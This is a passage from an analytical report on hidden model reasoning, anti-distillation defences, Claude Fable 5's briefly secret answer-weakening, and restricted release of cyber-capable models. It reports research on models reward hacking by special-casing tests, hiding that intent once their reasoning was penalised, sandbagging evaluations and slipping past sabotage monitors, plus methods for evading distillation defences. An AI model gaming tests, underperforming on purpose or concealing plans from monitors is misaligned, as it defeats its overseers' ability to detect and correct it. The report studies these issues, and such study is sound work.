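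The French technology site KultureGeek notes that these are Anthropic's own measurements and have not been independently audited. The company can only count extraction that it recognises, so its count would also fall if some distillers switched to a method it didn't notice. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences. The wide range, from 10 to 100, also suggests that the estimate is rough.

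Anthropic says the classifier's false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks, is below 0.1 per cent. Whether that is low enough depends on how common extraction is. Suppose a classifier with a false positive rate of exactly 0.1 per cent catches 95 per cent of extraction attempts and screens a million requests. If one request in 100 is an extraction attempt, it would block 9,500 attempts and 990 legitimate requests. If only one in 10,000 is, it would block 95 attempts and about 1,000 legitimate requests, so more than nine in ten blocks would be mistakes.

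The filter's mistakes matter more now that some cost customers money. Around early June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for requests that Claude refused before producing any output. Since 24 September, it has again charged for some blocked requests, if it considers the filter accurate enough. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, but that it also applies to customers whom the filter blocks by mistake.

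OpenAI instead tested its defences by having six AI models mount automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. This kind of test doesn't depend on identifying real distillers, but it covers only the attacks that were tried.

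The average cost of a transcript is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If we assume that each attempt costs one cent, such a fall in the success rate would raise the cost of a transcript from about two cents to $5. The 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's Qwen experiment would cost about $15,000 before the fall and $4 million after it. Alibaba could afford $4 million, but it would need to make 400 million attempts, more than two and a half times as many as in its whole three-month campaign against Claude, while the developer kept closing its accounts.

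However, an average across methods can make the defence look stronger than it is, because a distiller would use only the method that works best. If one method still succeeded 5 per cent of the time, 16 million attempts would be enough.

Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. At the list prices of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, a trillion tokens would bring in between $5 million and $25 million. Even the revenue from several trillion would be small compared with the billions that Anthropic spends on research and training every six months. A developer could accept that loss with little or no concern for public safety, although turning the traffic away may benefit the public.

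### What customers and researchers lose

Programmers objected as soon as OpenAI announced the policy. Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that, as someone who builds software on language models, he was "not at all happy" with it. When such software gives a wrong answer, its maker wants to know whether the model misread the question, lacked a fact or made a mistake partway through its reasoning, and the final answer often doesn't show which.

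Customers also can't check most of what they are paying for. If a model writes 5,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer at $25 per million tokens, the output costs 15 cents, and almost 14 cents of that is for text the customer never sees.

A summary of the model's reasoning helps, but it may leave out the part that matters. A model might work through a programming task for several pages, remark once that it could pass the tests by special-casing them, and then do so. Another model summarizing those pages in a paragraph could describe the general approach accurately but omit the remark. It could also make muddled reasoning look orderly. Only the developer can measure how often either happens, because no one else has the full reasoning to compare with the summary.

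Rules against extraction can also hinder safety research. In September 2024, OpenAI sent warnings to some users whose questions it thought were attempts to extract o1's reasoning. Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's programmes that reward people for finding security flaws in generative AI, received one and complained that it interfered with his safety testing. The 2026 classifiers could hinder researchers in the same way when they test whether a model will reveal its reasoning.

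Hiding a model's raw reasoning also keeps academics from studying it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two inexpensive measures, legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that the answer needs). Any capable language model can score both using a prompt from the paper. But the scorer needs the raw text, so outsiders can't apply these measures to a model whose developer supplies only summaries.

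### Why hidden reasoning may stay more informative

The safety argument for hiding a model's reasoning starts from its value as a warning sign. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that developers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. On a hard enough task, a model cannot do all the work internally and has to write down intermediate steps, so it is difficult to keep a complicated plan out of the text. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, and government and non-profit testing bodies, also argued that training could easily destroy this ability to monitor models.

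OpenAI had already written in the o1 announcement that for monitoring to work, the model must be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users. A developer that shows the reasoning to millions of people will hear about rude remarks and dangerous details in it, and the quickest fix is to train the model not to produce them.

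The trouble with this remedy is easy to see in a simple formula. Let the reward for a task be

R = A(y) − λ · B(z),

where A(y) is the score for the answer, B(z) measures how bad the reasoning looks, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A model that plans to cheat can lower B(z) by giving up the plan, or by carrying it out without writing it down. If cheating raises A(y), the second option earns more.

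In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, where it learned to make tests pass without solving the problem. A second model that read the reasoning caught 95 per cent of the systematic cheating, compared with 60 per cent for one that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised suspicious reasoning, the model kept cheating but eventually stopped revealing its intention.

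DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning was public, gives some support to the idea that showing a model's reasoning leads developers to train the reasoning itself. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made it easier to read but slightly reduced performance. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek also graded both the reasoning and the answer for harmful content. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid this kind of pressure on reasoning.

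Still, hiding a model's reasoning from customers removes only one motive for training it to look good. A developer might also do so to reduce alarms from its own monitors, and customers would have no way to notice. Hiding the reasoning also removes a useful pressure to keep it readable, because nobody outside the company can complain if it isn't. Developers already have a reason to compress the reasoning, since shorter reasoning is cheaper to run.

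Secrecy could even encourage a developer to abandon readable reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists latent reasoning, in which a model does its intermediate work in internal numbers instead of words, as one threat to monitorability. Latent reasoning would protect the trade secret better than summaries do, because a distiller would have no reasoning text to extract, but the developer would also have no text to monitor. Customers who had only ever seen summaries might not notice the change.

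### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, the evidence on OpenAI's hidden reasoning was still reassuring. A study by researchers at OpenAI and three universities tested whether models could control what they wrote in their reasoning, for instance by avoiding the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. A model that can't do this would probably also struggle to hide a plan from a monitor that reads its reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time with reasoning 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

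Across more than 13 models, the rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models showed customers their raw reasoning, so the study does not show a simple link between visibility and control. More of the usual reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, lowered control by more than a factor of ten. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised control by up to four percentage points.

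The findings on GPT-6 Astra, released six months later, were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that Astra could control its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities without being caught. It could also sometimes get past the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks.

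OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they are better evidence of what it can do under instruction than of what it does unprompted. Still, the decline is evidence that hiding reasoning from customers isn't enough to preserve its value as a warning sign. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to examine a model that don't depend on its reasoning text.

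The decline also makes one of OpenAI's encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 90 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60 per cent of Astra's, half as many flags would mean only 25 per cent less misbehaviour. Outsiders need the actual detection rates to judge the improvement.

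### Outside evaluators with access to raw reasoning

A few outside organisations have read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models, and this changed what they could conclude. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, received GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release in August 2025. It found passages in which the model identified that it was being tested and sometimes correctly named METR as the tester. A model that detects a test may behave better there than elsewhere. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

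In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of such actions by o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across a range of tests. However, the raw reasoning showed that the trained models more often considered whether they were being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests, a limitation not visible in the rates alone.

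Neither group could have reached these conclusions as firmly from answers and summaries alone. But both needed the developer's permission, and a developer that can approve a report can also delay or soften it. The findings would be more independent if such groups had a fixed right of access and the developer could remove only trade secrets.

Letting an evaluator read the model's reasoning would do a developer little commercial harm. The evaluator may need a few thousand transcripts, a small fraction of the number DeepSeek used in its Qwen experiment, and can read them on the developer's own computers under a contract. Fear of distillation is a good reason to withhold reasoning from anonymous customers who could collect it in bulk, but not from a known evaluator.

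### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can read its reasoning. Researchers can also change a step and let the model continue from there, to test whether that step affected the answer. In 2025, a team at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint about the answer and checked how often their reasoning mentioned the hint when they used it. DeepSeek R1's reasoning did so 39 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25 per cent. Visible reasoning can thus leave out what led to an answer, and researchers learned this partly because they could read R1's.

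OpenAI has shown that a developer can publish reasoning without training it to look good. When it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said it had put no direct training pressure on their reasoning, so that others could monitor it. It also advised companies using the models not to show the raw reasoning to their customers, because it might contain false or harmful material. This advice weakens the safety argument for hiding reasoning from everyone, since the same precautions could protect the public while researchers read the text. It doesn't affect the commercial argument, because anyone trying to distill the model could read the text too.

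Studying open models is an imperfect substitute for studying closed ones. In the March 2026 study, larger open-weight models had more control over their reasoning than smaller ones, so results from a small model may not hold for a model like Astra. Researchers can look for such a change themselves in an open model, but they learned of the change in Astra because OpenAI chose to publish it.

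## Claude Fable 5 and secretly weakened answers

Customers who can't see a model's reasoning can still judge the model by its answers, as long as the developer doesn't deliberately weaken them. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5, would give some customers deliberately weaker help without telling them. The company dropped the secrecy within two days. Three months later, the US government recommended a similar method against distillers. Researchers have been developing techniques for this since 2025.

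### The fourth safeguard

Fable 5, released on 9 June, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but has more safeguards. Classifiers screened requests for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the customer received a notice.

Anthropic described a fourth safeguard on page 13 of the 319-page system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Willison (2026) reproduces the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. That wording includes three examples of affected work: building pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), building systems that spread training over many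 chips, and designing AI chips.

For these requests, Fable would keep answering, but less effectively, and the customer would get no notice. Anthropic named three possible methods. It could change the text of the request before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, which work like abliteration in reverse: instead of removing a direction from the model's internal state h, the developer adds one,

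h′ = h + αs,

where s is the direction for some behaviour and α sets the strength. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which means training a small set of extra weights that change how the model behaves.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The share of requests affected could be much higher within those organisations. If exactly 0.1 per cent of organisations had sent all the affected requests and used Claude as much as the average customer, about 30 per cent of their requests would have received weaker answers. If they had used it ten times as much, the share would have been 3 per cent.

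The company gave two reasons. It worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose risks similar to those of its own models but lack comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. It also pointed out that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and argued that enforcing the ban through the model "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

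The launch announcement listed only the three visible safeguards and promised that users would know whenever one triggered. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay that tries to make the best case for the policy before criticising it, calls the omission of the silent safeguards quite misleading. Anthropic disclosed the policy elsewhere, where few customers would look.

### Two days in June

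People who rarely agree were quick to criticise the policy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, said that concentrating such abilities would slow scientific progress.

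Anthropic gave in late on 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as was already the case for the other three subjects. API customers would get a refusal with a stated reason. The company said, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right."

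*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for keeping the safeguard invisible. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release Fable sooner, with very few false positives. By this account, much of the benefit of secrecy was the commercial advantage of an earlier launch, although customers would also have gained from having fewer harmless requests blocked.

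Anthropic warned that the change might cause more false positives for users while it refined the classifiers. One reader of the essay on the silent safeguards reported that Fable had already switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader said the work was so good that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

The 11 June revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) keeps both reasons for restricting frontier development and drops only the secrecy. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to abandon this category of refusals. Lambert credited the company for changing course quickly but said it had not fully repaired the broken trust.

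### Slower rivals and harder probing

The safety case for the limits is that a strong model can help its users build the next one. A careless developer who can rent that help may reach dangerous abilities sooner, before it has safeguards for them. Withholding the help gives everyone more time to prepare. This argument applies even if the model can't replace researchers. The system card put Mythos 5 well below the level of Anthropic's human engineers and found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress, but such a model can still save a team many hours.

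It is unclear how much delay the limits would have caused. A developer that Fable refused could turn to another company's model or an open-weight one, as Zhipu did when Fable's cyber safeguards blocked its distillation attempt. The limits also did not apply to Anthropic. Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

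The argument for secretly weakening answers is that it gives attackers less feedback to learn from. Automated methods for getting round a classifier send many versions of a request and keep the changes that get closer to an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such a method to find prompts that defeat Anthropic's classifiers in general. Attackers can't immediately tell from a slightly worse answer whether an attempt failed, as they could from a notice.

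Suppose Fable normally solves a certain kind of task 80 per cent of the time, and the weakened version solves it 60 per cent of the time. To detect the difference reliably, an attacker would need about 80 attempts with each version of the request and a way to score the answers, whereas a visible block shows up in a single attempt. A distiller on Alibaba's scale could afford that many attempts, but an academic with a small budget probably couldn't. The large companies that hidden limits are meant to stop are therefore the most able to discover them, though even they would need to know what Fable's full-strength answers look like.

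The essay on the silent safeguards also argues that if hidden weakening resists attack better than a notice, it is odd that Anthropic reserved it for AI development and used notices for biological weapons and hacking, where a successful attack could do more immediate damage.

### Trust, safety research and outside tests

A customer who knows that some answers are deliberately weak has to wonder about every bad one. Suppose Fable normally fails at 10 per cent of a researcher's tasks and the weakened version fails at 50 per cent. A researcher who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the work falls under the limits then gets a bad answer. The probability that Anthropic weakened it is

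0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56 per cent.

A randomly chosen request has a 0.03 per cent chance of falling under the limits, and the same calculation then gives only 0.15 per cent. Most customers would still have been right to trust their answers, and the policy would have done most of its damage among people who work on AI.

Many of these people work on safety. Studying how training data affects a model's honesty requires a pretraining pipeline, and studying a model's internal states requires much the same code as improving the model. The essay's author had asked many friends in safety research whether their projects would trigger the limits. Almost none could tell, and they were reluctant to use Fable at all. Anthropic intended to target frontier development narrowly, but this didn't help them much because they couldn't see where the boundary was.

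Secrecy would also have removed a way of correcting the classifier. When a safeguard openly blocks a harmless request, the customer complains and the developer can fix the mistake. If nobody outside the company can see the mistakes, nobody complains, and the developer could gradually extend the limits to other subjects unnoticed.

Secretly weakened answers could also have distorted outside tests. An independent group that measured how well Fable can do AI research might have tested the weakened version and published a score that was too low. Developers and governments watch this ability because it could speed up the development of more dangerous models. METR tested the model before release, so Anthropic's own risk assessment didn't rely on tests of the public version. But only the few organisations that Anthropic invites can test a model before release.

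Hidden weakening also resembles sabotage by a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Safety researchers look for such sabotage, and in the same system card Anthropic assesses the risk that a misaligned model would undermine research at other well-resourced AI companies. Anthropic considers the overall risk from misalignment very low. But if a model did sabotage a customer's research, customers who had learned to expect deliberate weakening by the developer would find the sabotage harder to recognise.

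### A safety reason that is also a commercial one

Both of Anthropic's stated reasons favour the same restriction, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The revised system card still has a heading that refers to "the initial version of our competitive use safeguards". Anthropic had also confidentially filed for its share sale just over a week before the launch, when a lasting lead over rivals would have been especially valuable.

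In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert argues that the measure looked more like protecting a market position than like safety. His best evidence is that Anthropic built a classifier for hacking but not the same kind for AI development. He asks why it didn't, if it considered the two equally dangerous. Anthropic later explained that a robust classifier takes time to build, which partly answers his question. The explanation also suggests that the company preferred releasing Fable with a hidden limit to waiting until it had a visible one.

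The design of the limits also suggests that safety was not the only motive. They applied according to the subject of the request, so a rival with better safeguards than Anthropic's would have received the same weakened help as a careless one. A measure based only on safety would be designed to distinguish between them, for instance by giving full access to developers that passed an outside audit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, however, considers it legitimate for Anthropic to keep its best models from competitors, whatever its mix of motives. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, he regards only the secrecy as a serious mistake.

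The limits also cost the company very little. If customers paid average prices for the affected traffic, it would account for $300,000 of every $1 billion in sales, and customers who didn't know about the weakening would presumably have kept paying twice the price of Opus. A company may adopt a restriction that costs so little and hinders competitors even if the safety benefit is doubtful, so its willingness to impose the restriction is poor evidence that the benefit is real.

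### Altered answers for distillers

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the distillation campaigns less useful. This method also involves secrecy, because a distiller who notices an altered answer can discard it.

Secretly weakening answers to distillers is easier to justify than Fable's limits, which would have applied to paying customers using their own names. A distiller who uses fake accounts and stolen cards has a weak claim to honest service. But the developer acts on suspicion, and a customer it wrongly suspects would get worse answers without being told, so they wouldn't know to appeal.

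Even when a developer correctly suspects distillation, altered answers can reach the wrong people. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests to Claude. Someone who asked Moonshot's assistant for working code might get code that an American company had deliberately made worse. If the alteration introduced a security flaw, it could harm people who had nothing to do with the distillation, a risk that a visible refusal doesn't carry.

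The advisory also states that the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of the data they collect, partly to detect such countermeasures. An alteration therefore has to be subtle enough to pass those checks but damaging enough to spoil the training, which is difficult.

Anthropic already uses one form of the method. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that leaked Claude Code source code showed the company's servers silently adding descriptions of invented software tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on the resulting transcripts might learn to call tools that don't exist.

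### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known technique for altering answers. The technique changes how the teacher model picks each token, to try to keep the text useful to a reader while making a student model that trains on it worse.

The developer doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. Let ℓ be the proxy's loss on some task, such as solving mathematics problems, so that a higher ℓ means worse performance. If the proxy with parameters θ takes one small training step of size η on the token v, its loss changes by about

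η · ⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇log p_P(v; θ)⟩,

where p_P(v; θ) is the probability the proxy gives to v, the symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase, and the angle brackets measure how far two directions agree. A positive result means that training on v would make the proxy worse.

Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But the angle brackets give the same value in either order, so the developer can instead ask how the probability of v changes when the proxy moves a small distance ε in the direction g = ∇ℓ(θ), which makes it slightly worse at the task:

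D(v) = [log p_P(v; θ + εg) − log p_P(v; θ)] / ε.

The developer needs to compute g only once. After that, it runs the original proxy and the slightly worse copy side by side and gets D for all tokens at once. Tokens that the worse copy likes better than the original does are the ones that would harm a student. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp( log p_T(v) / τ + λ · D(v) ),

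where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the usual setting for randomness and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ = 0 and τ = 1, the teacher samples normally. Suppose it would choose "so" with 60 per cent probability and "thus" with 40 per cent, and that λ · D is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "thus". The probabilities become about 36 and 64 per cent. Either word suits the reader, but the text now contains more of the word that harms the student.

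Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a small Qwen model as the proxy and a small Llama model as the student. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the teacher could still get 70 per cent right while producing text that made the student worse than it was before training. Simply making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent.

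The method also harms people who read the reasoning. At a setting where the teacher scored 82 per cent, one sample was nearly normal except that it named the girl in the problem "Stingy Betty". At about 71 per cent, another sample began by repeating the word "fiber", then claimed that its main role was to provide a type of network request, and then solved the problem correctly. At 28 per cent, the text was mostly nonsense in two languages. A customer who wants to check the reasoning would notice the odd text long before accuracy fell to 28 per cent.

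### How well the defence holds up

Savani and colleagues tested their method on a student that trains on everything the teacher writes. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) used a student that also estimated, during training, how much each example would help it on held-out problems and gave the helpful ones more weight. The table shows their results on GSM8K, including results for their own defence, which needs less compute. In that defence, the teacher avoids text to which it assigns a much higher probability than a small proxy model does.

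| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student trained on everything equally | Student that favours useful examples | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Allouah and colleagues' method | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's accuracy by only about 5 percentage points against the better distiller, roughly as much as it lowered the teacher's. The teacher's error rate rose from 13 to 18 per cent, so ordinary users would have seen about 40 per cent more wrong answers. Each answer would also have taken almost three times as much computing time.

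Libon and colleagues found even simpler ways around the defence. Deleting repeated passages from the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. Asking again when an answer was wrong, which any legitimate user of a weakened model would also do, had a similar effect. When the interface let them start every answer with the word "First", the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at higher query budgets. The researchers warn that a company relying on such a defence may feel safe and stop looking for a better one.

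Serious distillers also continue training after they have copied the answers. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained student models on altered text and then by reinforcement learning. When the alterations were weak or moderate, the students were almost as good in the end as one that had learned from unaltered text. Only alterations strong enough to ruin the teacher model's own performance did lasting damage to the students. Even the weakest alterations they tried lowered the teacher's accuracy by a tenth, which they think is already too much for a commercial product. Their students were much smaller than commercial models, so the result may not carry over exactly.

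Several newer methods are designed to damage the text less visibly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters the sentences in which a model reconsiders its approach, because these matter most for training the student model; altering random sentences had much less effect. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) aims to avoid the sudden changes of language that the original method can cause in the reasoning. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the reasoning, which still affected the student after an older program paraphrased the text.

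It is doubtful that any of these defences would stop a determined company. *DistillGuard* (2026), a comparison of such defences, notes that a distiller collecting mathematics or code can check the final answers with a solver or a set of tests and discard the wrong ones. It tested only naive distillers, so it describes its measurements as upper bounds on the protection. Altered answers are also worse for everyone who receives them. The developer can spare most customers by altering only the answers it gives to suspected distillers, but the defence then depends on how accurately the developer identifies them.

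### Open restrictions on rivals

Developers can also restrict competitors openly, through contracts and by closing accounts. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing products. The clause expressly includes developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, that could cover a student who trains a small spam filter with Claude's help. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. Clauses this broad let the company decide whom to pursue, so safety researchers have to rely on its goodwill.

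In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. According to Wired, Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had broken Anthropic's terms by using its programming tools shortly before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation.

The exception shows how a company can protect its business without giving up a useful safety practice. Later that month, the two companies published results from safety tests they had run on each other's models. Such tests are informative only if the model answers normally. If Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude for OpenAI instead of closing its accounts, OpenAI could not have trusted its results. But the exception is voluntary, and Anthropic could withdraw it.

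On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to cut off Cursor, a popular programming tool, from its models after SpaceX bought the company. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, so OpenAI would have been supplying a direct competitor. It proposed 12 November as the cut-off date, which gave Cursor and its users about eleven weeks to find alternatives. Many of those users don't compete with OpenAI. An open cut-off can hurt them too, but they know about it and can take their work elsewhere.

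## Limited release of the strongest models: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic let only about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview. This was a much broader restriction than OpenAI's announced cutoff of Cursor, which still let everyone else buy OpenAI's models. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too good at breaking into software to release publicly. Sceptics suspected that the company lacked the chips to serve more customers, or wanted to keep competitors from copying the model.

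### Who got access

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, along with a programme for using it to repair important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

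Anthropic said it limited the release because Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and other developers would soon have equally capable models. It wanted defenders to find and fix the flaws first. A wider release of such models would have to wait for better safeguards, which Anthropic planned to test on a less dangerous Opus model.

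In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included power, water and telephone companies and healthcare providers (Engadget, *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Access changed several more times that year.

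| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, if they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations |
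| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public again |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals approved under a programme with three levels of access |

OpenAI restricted only GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, the highest danger level in its safety rules. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. Two days later OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users and API customers. It planned to loosen the cyber restrictions for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

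### The case that Mythos Preview was dangerous

The best outside evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker who is already inside must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

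Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost at most $12,500 at the Glasswing prices. With three successes in ten attempts, a complete takeover would cost no more than about $42,000 on average. A criminal gang that expects a large ransom could afford this. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but the institute could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

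The flaws that Anthropic disclosed suggest that even well-secured software was at risk. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The maintainers have fixed these flaws, so outsiders can check that they were real.

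It is less clear that the danger required such a narrow release, because a competitor caught up within weeks. On 30 April, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 was publicly available, with safeguards. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better, since two equally good models with nine successes between them in twenty attempts would differ by at least this much about 37 per cent of the time.

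OpenAI may have accepted a risk that Anthropic was right to avoid, or good safeguards may have been enough for a public release. The institute's results can't show which is true, because they measure what a model can do when someone directs it to attack, not how often its safeguards would stop a criminal.

### The case that Anthropic was short of compute

Anthropic was struggling to serve its existing customers. The Information reported that the company's annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and that Claude became less reliable because Anthropic couldn't add servers fast enough. The outlet also quotes an unpublished blog post, which Anthropic had accidentally exposed, that described Mythos as very expensive to serve and said the company would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

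That draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later claim, reported in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026), that safety was its only motive for the restriction. A draft isn't a final decision, but this one listed cost as a condition for general release before any critic had raised the issue of cost.

Around the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, citing the Wall Street Journal. An Anthropic spokesperson answered, "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

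Both the draft and the spokesperson could be right. The $100 million in free use was worth about two days of Anthropic's sales at the time, so the company could probably serve 50 or even 120 organisations. Serving everyone who pays for Claude would be harder, especially subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly fee however much they use. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that any chip running Mythos for subscribers would be unavailable to other customers.

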